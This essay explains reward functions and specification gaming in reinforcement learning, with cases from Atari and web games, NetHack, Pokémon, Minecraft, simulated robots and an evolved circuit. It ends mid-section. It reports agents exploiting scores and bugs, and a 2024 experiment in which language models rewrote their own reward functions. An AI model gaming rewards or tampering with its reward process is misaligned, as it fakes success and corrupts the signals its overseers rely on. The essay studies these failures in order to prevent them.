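# Loopholes in dense reward functions: what the Atari and faulty-reward cases show about AI safety

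## What a reward function is and how it can be gamed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error, without anyone having to show it the right moves. The program acts and receives a number that scores what happened. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm shifts the program towards whatever brought higher numbers. The method has been used to train programs that beat the best human players at Go and poker, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also lists fusion-reactor control and chip design among its applications. Its characteristic weakness is that the program learns to raise the number, which may be a poor measure of what the designer wanted. For example, an agent steering a boat in the racing game CoastRunners circled for points and never finished the race.

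### The learning loop

The agent is the learning program. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as a game, a simulated body, or a computer's file system. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Many tasks break up into episodes, such as one game of chess or one shift of cleaning, after which the environment resets and the agent tries again.

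The total reward over an episode is the return, and training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return, as Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out. Most methods count later rewards for less. They multiply each reward by a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. If r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on, the discounted return is

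G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a reward of 100 on the fortieth step adds only about 13.5 to the return. Discounting also keeps the return finite when an episode never ends. One point per step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 here. An agent that has to choose between the two therefore gets a higher return by collecting one point per step forever than by working forty steps for the reward of 100.

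### From the designer's aim to a number

The reward function is the rule that turns what happens in the environment into the number the agent is trained to maximise. It is often a short piece of code, and sometimes a network that has learned from human judgements. For chess the rule is easy to write: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Most tasks have no built-in score like this, so the designer has to write a rule that stands in for the aim. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent gets. The true objective is what the designer wants, whether or not it is written down, and the proxy reward is the reward used in training.

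One reason a reward function may be only a proxy for what its designer wants is that the designer overlooked something. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a designer who rewards a robot for reaching a pot of gold and for keeping to dirt paths. She doesn't foresee that the robot might meet lava, so her reward function contains nothing about lava, and the robot drives straight through it.

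The other difficulty is measurement. An office-cleaning robot sees the office only through its camera, so a designer may have to reward it according to the messes it sees. The robot can then get a perfect score by shutting off its camera. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which uses this example, notes that in principle some reward function over the robot's actions and observations always matches the true objective, but that function often involves such complicated long-term dependencies that nobody could use it.

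A proxy can also track the designer's aim well until a system is trained to maximize it. The same paper gives the example of a designer who notices that a robot's success at cleaning goes up with the amount of bleach it uses, and then rewards it for using bleach. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once someone makes it a target.

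### Why designers pay along the way

A designer who can state the desired result exactly may still be unable to train an agent on it. An agent starts out acting more or less at random, so if the only reward comes at the end of a long task, it has to stumble on the whole solution before it learns anything. This is called the exploration problem. If a task takes ten steps, and only one of six possible actions is right at each step, a random agent succeeds about once in 60 million attempts. *Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the point that the chance of success shrinks exponentially as the task gets longer.

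Even after an agent succeeds, a single reward at the end does not identify which actions earned it. This is the problem of credit assignment. *VICT* (2026) points out that methods for training language-model agents often give every action in an attempt the same credit, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt receives as much as the step that solved the task.

Recent papers on such agents measure the problem. A common training method runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that scored above the group's average. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that group. *Tev* (2026) describes a set of 192 attempts in 24 groups in which the final reward was 0 every time. *FALCA* (2026), which presents a system for multi-step search questions, reports identical rewards in about 66% of groups. When rewards were added for segments of an attempt and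 for single turns, the average test score rose from 61.2 to 64.7. The higher score shows a real gain in performance, but it doesn't measure whether the added rewards opened new loopholes.

A sparse reward comes rarely, often only at the end of an episode, while a dense reward comes frequently, for example for each target hit. Designers who start from a sparse reward often add a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide learning towards the final result. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) warn in *Specification gaming* that shaping rewards can change which policy is best, and they trace the circling boat to this problem. Potential-based shaping, a special form of shaping, avoids it.

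### A cleaning robot in numbers

The standard classroom example comes from the chapter *Intelligent Agents* in Russell and Norvig's textbook. A designer measures a vacuum-cleaning robot by how much dirt it cleans up in a shift. The robot can maximise that measure by cleaning up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and cleaning it up again.

An invented example shows how large the difference can be. A robot has a shift of 100 steps in a room of ten squares, each with one unit of dirt. In each step it can either clean one square or tip out its bin, which puts the dirt back where it was. One policy is to clean the room and stop. The other is to clean the room, tip out the dirt and start over. Without discounting, the returns are as follows.

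| Reward function | Clean once, then stop | Clean, tip out, repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point per unit of dirt collected | 10 | 91 |
| 1 point per clean square at each step | 955 | 496 |
| 1 point if the whole floor is clean at the end | 1 | 0 |

Under the first reward function, the robot that leaves nine squares dirty earns nine times as much as the one that leaves the room clean. Discounting narrows the gap, but at γ = 0.95 the first robot's return is still about 18.5, compared with about 8.0 for the second.

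The second reward function is the textbook's own fix, and it ranks the two policies correctly. The third also ranks them correctly, but it uses less information. It gives no reward for a room that is nine-tenths clean, which makes it harder to learn from. It also gives the full point to a robot that spends the whole shift making and clearing messes, as long as the floor is clean on the last step.

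### How often a reward pays and how much it assumes

People often confuse how often a reward arrives with how many assumptions it contains about the way the task gets done. The cleaning robot shows the difference. A point per clean square per step is about as dense as a reward can be, but it assumes only that clean floors are good and that more of them for longer is better. A point per unit of dirt collected rewards the well-behaved robot on only ten steps out of a hundred, but it creates a loophole by also assuming that dirt once collected stays collected. The textbook's general advice is to measure what one wants in the environment, not how one thinks the agent should behave.

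A sparse reward can also depend on a wrong assumption about how to achieve the goal. For example, a chess program might receive a single reward at the end of each game, equal to the value of the pieces it has captured. This reward is based on the assumption that capturing pieces is the way to win, so a program trained on it could learn to capture pieces and still lose.

Here, a minimal reward means one that depends only on the final result and includes nothing about how to reach it. Minimal rewards are usually sparse because final results tend to come at the end, so the two ideas are easy to confuse. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey of training methods for language models, combines them in its case for simple rewards. It argues that sparse rewards are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom, and that each added shaping term gives the policy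 something new to exploit. The claim about shaping terms is about the number of assumptions in the reward, while the claim about sparse rewards, read literally, is about how often the reward is given. The clean-square reward is a reason to doubt the claim about sparse rewards, because giving it on every step makes it no more vulnerable to the tipping trick.

### Gaming, hacking and tampering

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving what the designer intended. This definition closely follows the wording of Krakovna and colleagues. Many researchers call the same thing reward hacking, though usage varies somewhat. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) keeps "reward hacking" for what models learn during training and studies "specification gaming" in models already in use. *Inverse Reward Design* counts the tipping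 robot as reward hacking but the drive through the lava as a negative side effect, because the designer left something out and the robot is not exploiting the score.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained an agent on a version of the cleaning task and observed a gap between the reward and the true objective. The grid has 25 cells, with four patches of dirt and a disposal bin. The agent can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. A simple sensor counts the cells where it detects no dirt, and the agent trains on changes in that count, plus a shaping reward for moving towards its next target. The true objective, which is not used in training, is the number of patches delivered to the bin.

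After 500 episodes, the agent's sensor count was 23 out of a possible 24, but its true score was 0. It had covered two patches of dirt with rugs and delivered none. The two rugs account for only the rise from 20 to 22. The last point could be a patch the agent picked up and never delivered, but the paper's tally of the run doesn't include one. Before any training, Osei had compared two hand-written policies over 20 random layouts. The policy that hid dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and the one that disposed of it properly averaged 23.9, so the proxy gave almost no incentive to dispose of dirt rather than hide it. Osei designed this world so that the sensor count and true score could differ, and trained on one fixed layout, so the result shows how gaming arises but not how common it is. The textbook's fix of rewarding clean squares works if the designer can see which squares are clean, but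 the same reward has a loophole if it relies on a sensor that a rug can fool.

In cases like this, the learning algorithm is working correctly. Krakovna and colleagues stress that an exploit is a success from the standpoint of algorithm design, produced by the same kind of search that led the Go program AlphaGo to its celebrated and unexpected "Move 37". A weaker algorithm might never have found the rug exploit. They conclude that specifying the task correctly matters more as algorithms improve.

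The fault can lie in the reward or in the environment. Dharna and colleagues sort their cases partly by whether the system games the training signal or breaks a constraint that the developers thought the environment imposed. Rewarding a robot for collecting dirt is a reward fault because it rewards the wrong thing. If a simulated robot could push dirt through a gap in the wall, where the simulator deletes it, that would be an environment fault, and the robot would earn the reward even if it were for clean floors.

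Everitt and colleagues define reward tampering as inappropriate influence on the reward process itself, and they expressly exclude the gaming of a reward function. An agent can tamper by altering the function, for instance by rewriting the code that computes its score, or by corrupting the information the function receives. A robot that tips out its dirt is gaming the function, because the score is still an accurate count of dirt collected. A robot that edits the stored score or tapes over the dirt sensor is tampering. Osei's rug is a borderline case, since it falsifies a reading without altering the sensor. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* does not make this distinction and treats tampering, under the older name "wireheading", as one variety of reward hacking.

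Everitt and colleagues judged that the agents of their time were mostly incapable of serious tampering. That has changed somewhat. The review *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language models were trained on a series of increasingly gameable tasks and then rewrote their own reward functions, though less than 1% of the time. The review cautions that such a training sequence may not arise naturally.

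### The question and the evidence

Five kinds of evidence bear on whether a minimal reward, given only for the final result, leaves an agent less room for loopholes than a reward with more parts. Case reports are the most plentiful. Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples by 2020, and Dharna and colleagues have since published 26 accounts, 16 of them newly told by the researchers involved, though some of these describe successes rather than exploits. Mathematical theory can establish when an extra reward changes the best policy. Controlled experiments test the claim most directly, because they vary the reward while keeping the task fixed. Observations of language models, in training and in use, cover systems that many people now rely on. Researchers also audit published reward functions, looking for faults in rewards that designers wrote for real tasks.

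## Cases from Atari and other video games

Most of the well-known case reports come from video games, where researchers can often use the game's score as a ready-made reward function. Some of the best-documented loopholes are in these scores. Others are in rewards that researchers wrote because the game had no score or its score was too hard to learn from.

### The game score as a reward

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced a software interface that lets a learning program play hundreds of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The program sends a joystick action to an emulator, software that imitates the console. The emulator sends back the next screen and the contents of the console's memory. According to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), another layer of the software then works out the score from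 the screen and the memory and turns it into a reward. The reward on each step is the change in the score, so an agent whose score goes from 300 to 350 receives a reward of 50. Over a whole game these rewards add up to the final score, which *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes as the primary measure of an agent's performance.

The convention saves researchers a lot of work because one rule covers every game. Machado and colleagues also count it as a strength that an independent party developed the games, which keeps out experimenter bias. But the developers designed the scores for people. A score has to keep players interested from moment to moment, and it can leave out the point of the game because people playing a racing game, for example, already know they are supposed to win. An agent has only the score to go by, and the score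 is usually a dense proxy for good play. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can get the most points by "getting stuck" in a loop of small rewards and ignoring what people would consider the main goal.

Because scores differ so much in size from game to game, researchers often train agents on only the sign of each score change (+1, 0 or −1). With this "clipping", a thousand-point bonus counts for no more than a ten-point pellet, so the agent does best by scoring as often as it can. Training on unclipped scores favors large rewards instead. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) didn't clip, and they found agents concentrating on the most valuable events, sometimes neglecting the game's main objective. Their best Space Invaders agent hit the mother-ship every time it crossed the top of the screen. Most agents also train on the discounted return, even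 though researchers evaluate them on the plain score.

### Points that an agent can collect again and again

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people think the aim is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that the score would reflect how well a player raced. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016).

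The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It learned to turn in a large circle and time its movement so that it hit each target just as the target reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way on the track and didn't finish the race. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat can get by completing the course in the normal way. Clark and Amodei give no raw scores and no count of players or runs, so the 20 percent is only a rough guide to the size of the gap. The size matters less than the fact that circling was the better strategy when judged by points alone.

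Later accounts often get the source of the points wrong. In their DeepMind (2020) article on specification gaming, Krakovna and colleagues write that the agent "was given a shaping reward" for hitting blocks along the track. The points were the game's own score, which its developers had written for human players and OpenAI adopted as the reward. OpenAI did not add them to help the agent learn. If we take the race result as the true objective, we can still analyse the points as if they were a shaping reward, and the arithmetic of such loops is the same. But the case is not an example of a designer spoiling a sound minimal reward by adding terms. Clark and Amodei describe no agent trained on a reward for finishing, so we can't compare the circling boat with one.

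The other common mistake is to call CoastRunners an Atari game, as Dharna and colleagues do. OpenAI ran it in Universe, its platform for training agents on games, websites and other software. The launch announcement, *Universe* (2016), lists the Atari 2600 games separately from a much larger set of Flash games, which run in a web browser. It also mentions experiments on "several racing Flash games", without naming them. The text description of the screenshot in Clark and Amodei's post calls CoastRunners a web game, so it was almost certainly one of the browser games.

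The way the reward reached the agent depended on the platform. Universe could read success in an Atari game from the console's memory, but every Flash game stores its score differently, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read the number off the screen. OpenAI later wrote in *Retro Contest* that Universe environments were often unreliable because they depended on the screen. The lagoon exploit doesn't seem to have required a misread score, since the targets there were worth real points.

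Clark and Amodei suggest three remedies but don't report testing any of them on the boat. An agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would try to finish the course. People could rate the agent's episodes, and Clark and Amodei think a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer that the goal of a race is to finish. They add that this last approach could also fail, because an agent that had played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might conclude that leaving the road never matters much. Dharna and colleagues focus on the course instead. If the targets had been laid out a little differently, or if there had been no lagoon, the agent probably would not have learned to circle, even with the same scoring rule. A designer can't see this kind of loophole by reading only the reward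 function, because it also depends on where the targets are and how soon they reappear.

Agents can also exploit enemies as a repeatable source of reward. In the Atari game Alien, an agent trained by Chrabaszcz and colleagues picked up an item that made it invincible, went to the place where enemies enter the game, and collected points for each new arrival. It couldn't detect when the invincibility ended. In StarCraft II, agents rewarded for dealing damage let enemy shields recharge so that they could deplete the shields again.

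In the Atari game Road Runner, an agent can learn to score more points by getting itself killed. The player starts with three lives, has to outrun Wile E. Coyote, and scores by eating seeds and knocking out the Coyote (Gym documentation, *Road Runner*). *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes the exploit, which earlier researchers had already noticed. If the Road Runner dies at a precise moment on Level 1, the game sends it back to repeat part of that level. The agent earns more there than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Saunders and colleagues call this a local optimum, a strategy that beats every small variation on it but isn't the best overall, and they remark that a human player would never be stuck in it. They trained a second network to block actions that would lead to a death on Level 1. An early version stopped the usual exploit, but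 after 16 million frames the agent found another place to die, in the top right corner of the screen, where the network failed to recognise the danger.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues found a similar loop in Q*bert, a game about hopping between platforms. Their agent gathered some points at the start and then stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the edge. The enemy followed and died too. The agent lost a life, but the points for killing the enemy were enough to earn a new one, and the agent kept repeating the cycle.

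These agents learned by an evolution strategy, which, unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, uses only the final score from each game. In each round, the algorithm makes 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network and has each one play a game. It then builds the next network from a weighted average of the 50 highest-scoring alterations. Even a reward this sparse did not remove the baiting loop, because the final score still counted every enemy that went over the edge.

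Both death loops also depend on whether a training episode continues after the agent loses a life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues continued each episode after the first death to allow strategies that span several lives. The baiting loop is one such strategy. The team behind DQN, the first algorithm to reach human-level play on a large share of the Atari games, instead ended a training episode whenever the agent lost a life. Neither loop would earn anything in training under that rule, because the agent could not collect the points that come after its death. But Machado and colleagues advise against the rule, citing evidence that it can make agents play worse and arguing that agents should use as little game-specific information as possible. Under the protocol they recommend, an agent that dies loses only what the game itself takes away.

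### Points for something other than progress

In NetHack, a text-based dungeon game first released in 1987, the player has to reach the bottom of a randomly generated dungeon, take an amulet and carry it back to the surface, which players call Ascension. A program can easily detect Ascension, so a reward for it alone would be simple to write, but Dharna and colleagues note that agents ascend too rarely to learn from it. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which increases when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper into the dungeon.

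At the NetHack Challenge, a competition at the NeurIPS 2021 conference, many of the high-scoring agents learned to "camp" on the early levels, killing monsters there without trying to get further. Each new monster earned more points, so the loophole here too is partly repetition, but the score's main weakness is that it adds up several kinds of achievement, which lets an agent score well on the easiest one alone. Dharna and colleagues don't report how many agents camped, what they scored, or any fix. An obvious fix would be to reward agents for reaching a landmark deeper in the dungeon, but that can be exploited too. An agent later collected the reward for finding a character called the Oracle without going to find it.

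Pokémon Red presents the same difficulty, because an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it wins a badge, the game's main mark of progress. Peter Whidden, who trained an agent on the game, rewarded it for seeing new things. His program kept an index of shrunken screenshots and compared the current screen with them at each step. If none was similar enough, the agent received a reward and the new screen was added to the index. Whidden wrote this reward himself to guide the agent, so it is a better example than the points in CoastRunners of a reward that a designer adds to help an agent learn.

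The reward for new screens worked at first, and the agent soon left the room where the game begins and got outdoors. Then it stopped exploring and stayed in one part of the starting town, where there was animated water, flowers and a few characters walking about. Each screen could be rewarded only once, which was supposed to stop the agent from earning rewards through repetition. But the moving elements could combine to make a very large number of different screens. In an invented example, ten elements that could each be in any of four positions would produce more than a million screens without the agent taking a step. According to Whidden, whose account Dharna and colleagues reproduce, these random combinations gave a steady stream of novelty that was much easier to collect than the rewards for going on to the next town.

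He fixed it by raising the threshold for novelty, so that a screen had to differ more from earlier ones to earn a reward, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map. Researchers call this kind of trap the "noisy TV" problem, after an imagined agent that is rewarded for surprise and never leaves a screen of static. Dharna and colleagues point out that the trap in Pokémon required the combination of a reward for novelty, random animation, and an agent that sees raw pixels. An agent that perceived only that there were flowers in view would have had no reason to watch them move. They suspect, though, that such an agent might find another endless source of novelty in what it could perceive.

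### Points released by a bug

The baiting loop stays within the rules of Q*bert, but Chrabaszcz and colleagues also found an agent that broke them. After completing the first level, it jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game didn't advance to the second level, the platforms began to blink, and the agent quickly gained nearly a million points within the episode's time limit. The researchers could not explain why this happened.

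That figure is a peak, not a typical result. The team ran the training three times and tested each finished network on 30 games, which differed only in a short random delay at the start. The network that had found the bug triggered it unreliably, and 22 of its 30 games ended with a low score. Its average score was 263,242 ± 433,050. The networks from the other two runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

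| Q*bert training run | Average score over 30 test games |
|---|---|
| First, with the blinking platforms | 263,242 ± 433,050 |
| Second | 16,673 ± 6 |
| Third | 5,137 ± 4,094 |

A researcher who looked only at the averages would conclude that the first run had produced by far the best player. Somebody had to watch the games to find out what that player was doing. Another bug that is visible on screen occurred in Gym Retro, OpenAI's successor to Universe. In one clip in OpenAI's *Retro Contest*, an agent slips through the walls of a level, which lets it keep moving right and get a higher score.

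Montezuma's Revenge often appears alongside Q*bert in lists of exploited bugs, but it fits less well. The player explores a series of chambers, collecting keys and diamonds and avoiding traps. Unlike most games, it also has sparse rewards, and an agent that acts at random earns one only about once in half a million steps. In *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, Salimans and Chen (2018) addressed this by starting the agent near the end of a recorded human game. Whenever the agent matched the recorded score in at least 20 percent of attempts, they moved the starting point slightly earlier, until it was playing from the beginning. The agent reached 74,500 points, compared with 71,500 in the recording.

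Partway through, a key that the agent had already used reappeared, which let it take a different route from the one in the recording. In the notes to their published code, *atari reset*, Salimans and Chen attribute this to "a flaw in the emulator". In the paper, they call it a feature of the game that they hadn't known about and explain that the key returns after enough time. If the paper is right, the agent had learned a rule that its trainers didn't know, and there was nothing to patch. The score doesn't show which explanation is right, since Salimans and Chen credit the agent's lead over the recording to extra diamonds and don't say how many points the key added.

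*First return, then explore* (2020) documents two real bugs in the Atari version of the game. One appeared when the paper's agent, Go-Explore, passed one million points. The score counter rolled over, and the Arcade Learning Environment misread this as a reward of minus one million. No earlier agent had come near that score. The researchers patched the bug because training would otherwise have penalized the agent for its best games, and Go-Explore went on to beat the human record of 1.2 million.

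The second bug prevents a player on their last life from moving on to the next level. Losing a life carries no penalty, so one version of Go-Explore learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or return to a room's entrance faster. It often reached the treasure room at the end of a level on its last life and could not continue. The agent gained nothing from this bug, which made its habit of sacrificing lives ruinous when it would have been harmless in the original game.

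The Minecraft loophole came from a glitch in the game combined with a reward that checked the wrong thing. OpenAI researchers had trained a network to imitate people playing Minecraft in a large collection of online videos, then used reinforcement learning to teach it longer tasks. A player needs a crafting table to make a wooden pickaxe, and simple tools to gather the materials for better ones, so the researchers rewarded the agent for each item it obtained along the way.

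Dharna and colleagues describe a glitch that the agent found. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the crafting grid fills up, the item appears in the inventory although the player hasn't made it. This phantom item takes no materials to get, and nobody can use it. The agent still received a reward for having a crafting table in its inventory, so it learned to collect phantom items. Since a phantom table can't produce a pickaxe, the agent never started the sequence. The researchers think this is the main reason training from that network failed even at the steps before a pickaxe, one of the easier tools to make.

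The game didn't count the trick as crafting, so a reward based on its record of crafting events, rather than on the contents of the inventory, would not have rewarded it. The phantom crafting also didn't occur when the researchers kept the same reward but started from a second network, trained only on the opening minutes of human games, in which players repeatedly make tables and simple tools. They hypothesize that this network already tended strongly to craft things properly and so was less likely to fall into the shortcut.

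### A cheaper way to be paid

In all of these exploits, the reward is easier to collect than the real task is to do. Either the agent can collect the reward repeatedly, as with targets that come back, or the reward no longer tracks progress, as with a table that exists only in the inventory. How hard the exploit and the real task are depends on the agent as well as the game. Level 2 of Road Runner is hard only for a player who hasn't mastered it, and crafting a real table is hard only for a network that hasn't learned how.

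It matters whether the exploit would still earn more reward for an agent that was good at the task. In Minecraft it wouldn't, because an agent that can craft real tools goes on to earn larger rewards, and a phantom table then loses it more reward than it gains. Road Runner seems to be similar, if Saunders and colleagues are right that the death loop is only a local optimum. Agents in that position may escape through better training or a better starting point, without a change to the reward. The CoastRunners boat could not have escaped this way. By Clark and Amodei's account, the lagoon was worth more points than completing the course normally, so an agent that got better at racing would still have had a reason to return to it. Removing that reason would have required changing the points or the course.

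## Cases from simulated robots and evolved designs

Robot tasks have no built-in score like the one in CoastRunners, so in most of these cases researchers wrote the exploited reward term themselves to help the agent learn.

### Rewards for getting closer

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a goal a kilometre away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. They wrote that "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

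The bicycle earns reward on the half of each lap that brings it closer to the goal and loses nothing on the half that takes it further away. On a circle of that size, it gets 40 to 100 metres closer before turning back. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, 10 to 25 laps earn as much as riding all the way to the goal, though the agent is still at the start. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes the bicycle as circling near the goal, which suggests that it almost succeeded, but in the original account it had made no progress.

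Klassen reduces the problem to a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move subtracts 1 point, and reaching the goal adds 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move toward the goal.

| Extra reward | Step towards the goal | Step back | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| +3 for a step towards the goal | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| +3 for a step towards it, −3 for a step back | +2 | −4 | −2 |

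With the one-sided bonus, an agent that shuttles back and forth gains a point per round trip. Going straight to the goal from the far end earns 106 points, so without discounting or a time limit, shuttling scores more after 107 round trips. The designer can fix this by subtracting for a step back exactly what the bonus adds for a step forward. A round trip then loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus. This is called potential-based shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell published a proof in 1999 that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

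Forbes and colleagues attribute the story of a soccer-playing robot to the same 1999 paper. Its designers rewarded it for touching the ball, presumably because a player with the ball can do something useful with it. The robot learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate, touching it repeatedly. Murphy gives the example only as something that "might" happen. Neither account gives the size of the reward or the number of runs, so the soccer case is weaker evidence than the bicycle case, which the experimenters described themselves.

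### Keeping the small rewards small

A robot soccer team from the same period had a scoring rule that would have made vibrating useless. In *Evolving Team Darwin United*, Andre and Teller (1999) describe a team of eleven programs that they bred for the simulator league of RoboCup, an international robot soccer competition. Their method, genetic programming, repeatedly copies the best-scoring teams, altering and recombining them over many generations. The score had six parts, because a random team had only a tiny chance of scoring even one goal.

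One part gave credit for kicking the ball, but only if the player saw it roll out of kicking range. The scale of the parts mattered even more, and Andre and Teller set it so that each part outweighed all the lesser ones combined. Getting near the ball could change a team's score by at most a thousandth of a point and kicking it by at most a hundredth, while a goal counted for a full point and a win was worth 20 points more than a draw. Once a team could score goals, the other parts had a negligible effect. At RoboCup-98 the team finished in the middle of the rankings, with 17 teams above it.

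This scoring rule was far from minimal, but a team couldn't do well by making many kicks instead of scoring goals. Designers of later soccer robots have kept this principle. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a goal has a weight of 1,000 and speed towards the ball has a weight of 0.05, so one goal is worth 20,000 steps of moving towards the ball at one unit of speed.

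A large reward for goals only helps an agent that scores some, however. *Situational Awareness by Risk-Conscious Skills* (2016) describes a simulated striker that quickly settled for the rewards for dribbling from far out and for moving to the ball. It ended up standing on the ball to collect small positive rewards. It scored 1.7 goals on average, and its average reward was −0.3 because it also lost points for being behind in the game. Another agent had to reach a set level of performance, which it could not do with the small rewards alone. It scored 74 goals on average, and its average reward was well above that level.

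The striker would therefore have earned more reward by scoring than by standing on the ball, but it was stuck in a local optimum, like the agent in Road Runner. The bicycle agent, by contrast, kept earning reward for riding in circles however well it learned to ride.

### A brick that counted as lifted

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) tried to train a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Their minimal reward was 1 when the bricks were stacked and 0 otherwise, and an agent that started with both bricks on the table learned nothing from it. So they added rewards for intermediate steps, including 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it.

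The grasping reward tested whether the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, which Popov and colleagues describe as "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". But a brick's height depends on which part of it is measured. While still designing the reward, they found the agent flipping the brick over, and they traced this to a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the bottom face. When a brick lies upside down, its bottom face is on top, so the arm could raise the measured height without lifting the brick. A similar proxy also fooled people who judged a simulated claw from a single camera angle.

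The direct fix is to measure the height of a point that a flip doesn't raise, such as the centre of the brick. Krakovna and colleagues ask more broadly what conditions would reward only a proper stack. They say the reward already required that the arm had let go of the red brick and that the brick's bottom face was high off the floor. They add that its top face must be above its bottom face, which rules out the flip, and that its bottom face must line up with the top face of the blue brick. Leaving out any of these conditions makes the task easier to satisfy without stacking the bricks properly.

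Krakovna and colleagues present the flip as a failure to specify the final result. In the original paper, the fault was in an intermediate reward, and the reward for stacked bricks gave nothing for a flipped one. That distinction favours minimal rewards, since a minimal reward would not have contained the term the agent exploited. But a reward for the final result is not necessarily simple. As the list of conditions shows, the code needs several separate checks to determine that the bricks are stacked, and a designer can get any of them wrong.

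Popov and colleagues report two more failures from the same design process. In one, the agent learned from the rewards for reaching and grasping to grip the brick in a way that was no use for stacking. In the other, the agent held on to the brick and didn't stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. With the published values, an agent that held the brick right beside its destination received at most 0.5 per step, or 75 over an episode of 150 steps, while agents that reliably stacked the brick received more than 100. Stacking was the better policy, but the agent had to go through a few steps of lower reward to reach it. A reward function can therefore rank policies correctly and still keep an agent from learning the best one.

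The full set of staged rewards eventually taught the task. Another approach also worked, which rewarded only stacked bricks and changed where episodes began. Starting some episodes with the brick already in the gripper wasn't enough. But when each episode began at a random point along a successful run by an already trained controller, every agent learned to stack within a million steps. Salimans and Chen later used much the same idea in Montezuma's Revenge. This method removes the need for intermediate rewards, and with them the loopholes, but only if someone or something can already do the task well enough to supply the starting points.

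### Partial credit for noise

Loopholes of this kind can also appear in physical circuits. In a 2002 experiment retold by Dharna and colleagues, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design a real electronic circuit. The algorithm set the switches on a board of transistors, measured the circuit's output, and bred new settings from the ones that scored best. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that turns a steady power supply into a regular wave, in this case at 25,000 cycles per second. Bird and Layzell left out capacitors, the parts that normally set the timing, to see whether evolution would find another way.

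The score gave a circuit credit for producing any measurable signal, matching the target frequency, and holding that frequency steady. The credit for any signal, even noise, was meant to give the search an easier starting point.

Evolution produced a circuit with a nearly perfect score, but on an oscilloscope its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit used the board's metal tracks as an antenna and amplified radio waves from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, rather than generating its own wave. Bird and Layzell explained that the score "rewarded amplifiers, even if the output signal was noise", and that some amplified radio signals were stable enough over the two-millisecond sample to score well.

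Two things went wrong, and they need different corrections. First, the score gave credit for any signal, so the search bred from amplifiers. Without that credit, it would have been less likely to produce a radio, but also less likely to produce an oscillator. Second, the sample was too short. It lasted two milliseconds, which is only 50 cycles at the target frequency, and a longer recording would have picked up the fluctuation that the oscilloscope showed. A minimal score, with credit only for a steady wave at the right frequency, would have needed a longer sample just as much, because the radio got nearly full marks on those criteria in the short one.

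A designer could instead have shielded the board from outside signals. Dharna and colleagues therefore class the case as an exploit of the environment, since the score was valid only if any wave coming out of the circuit had started there.

### Which part of the body may touch the ground

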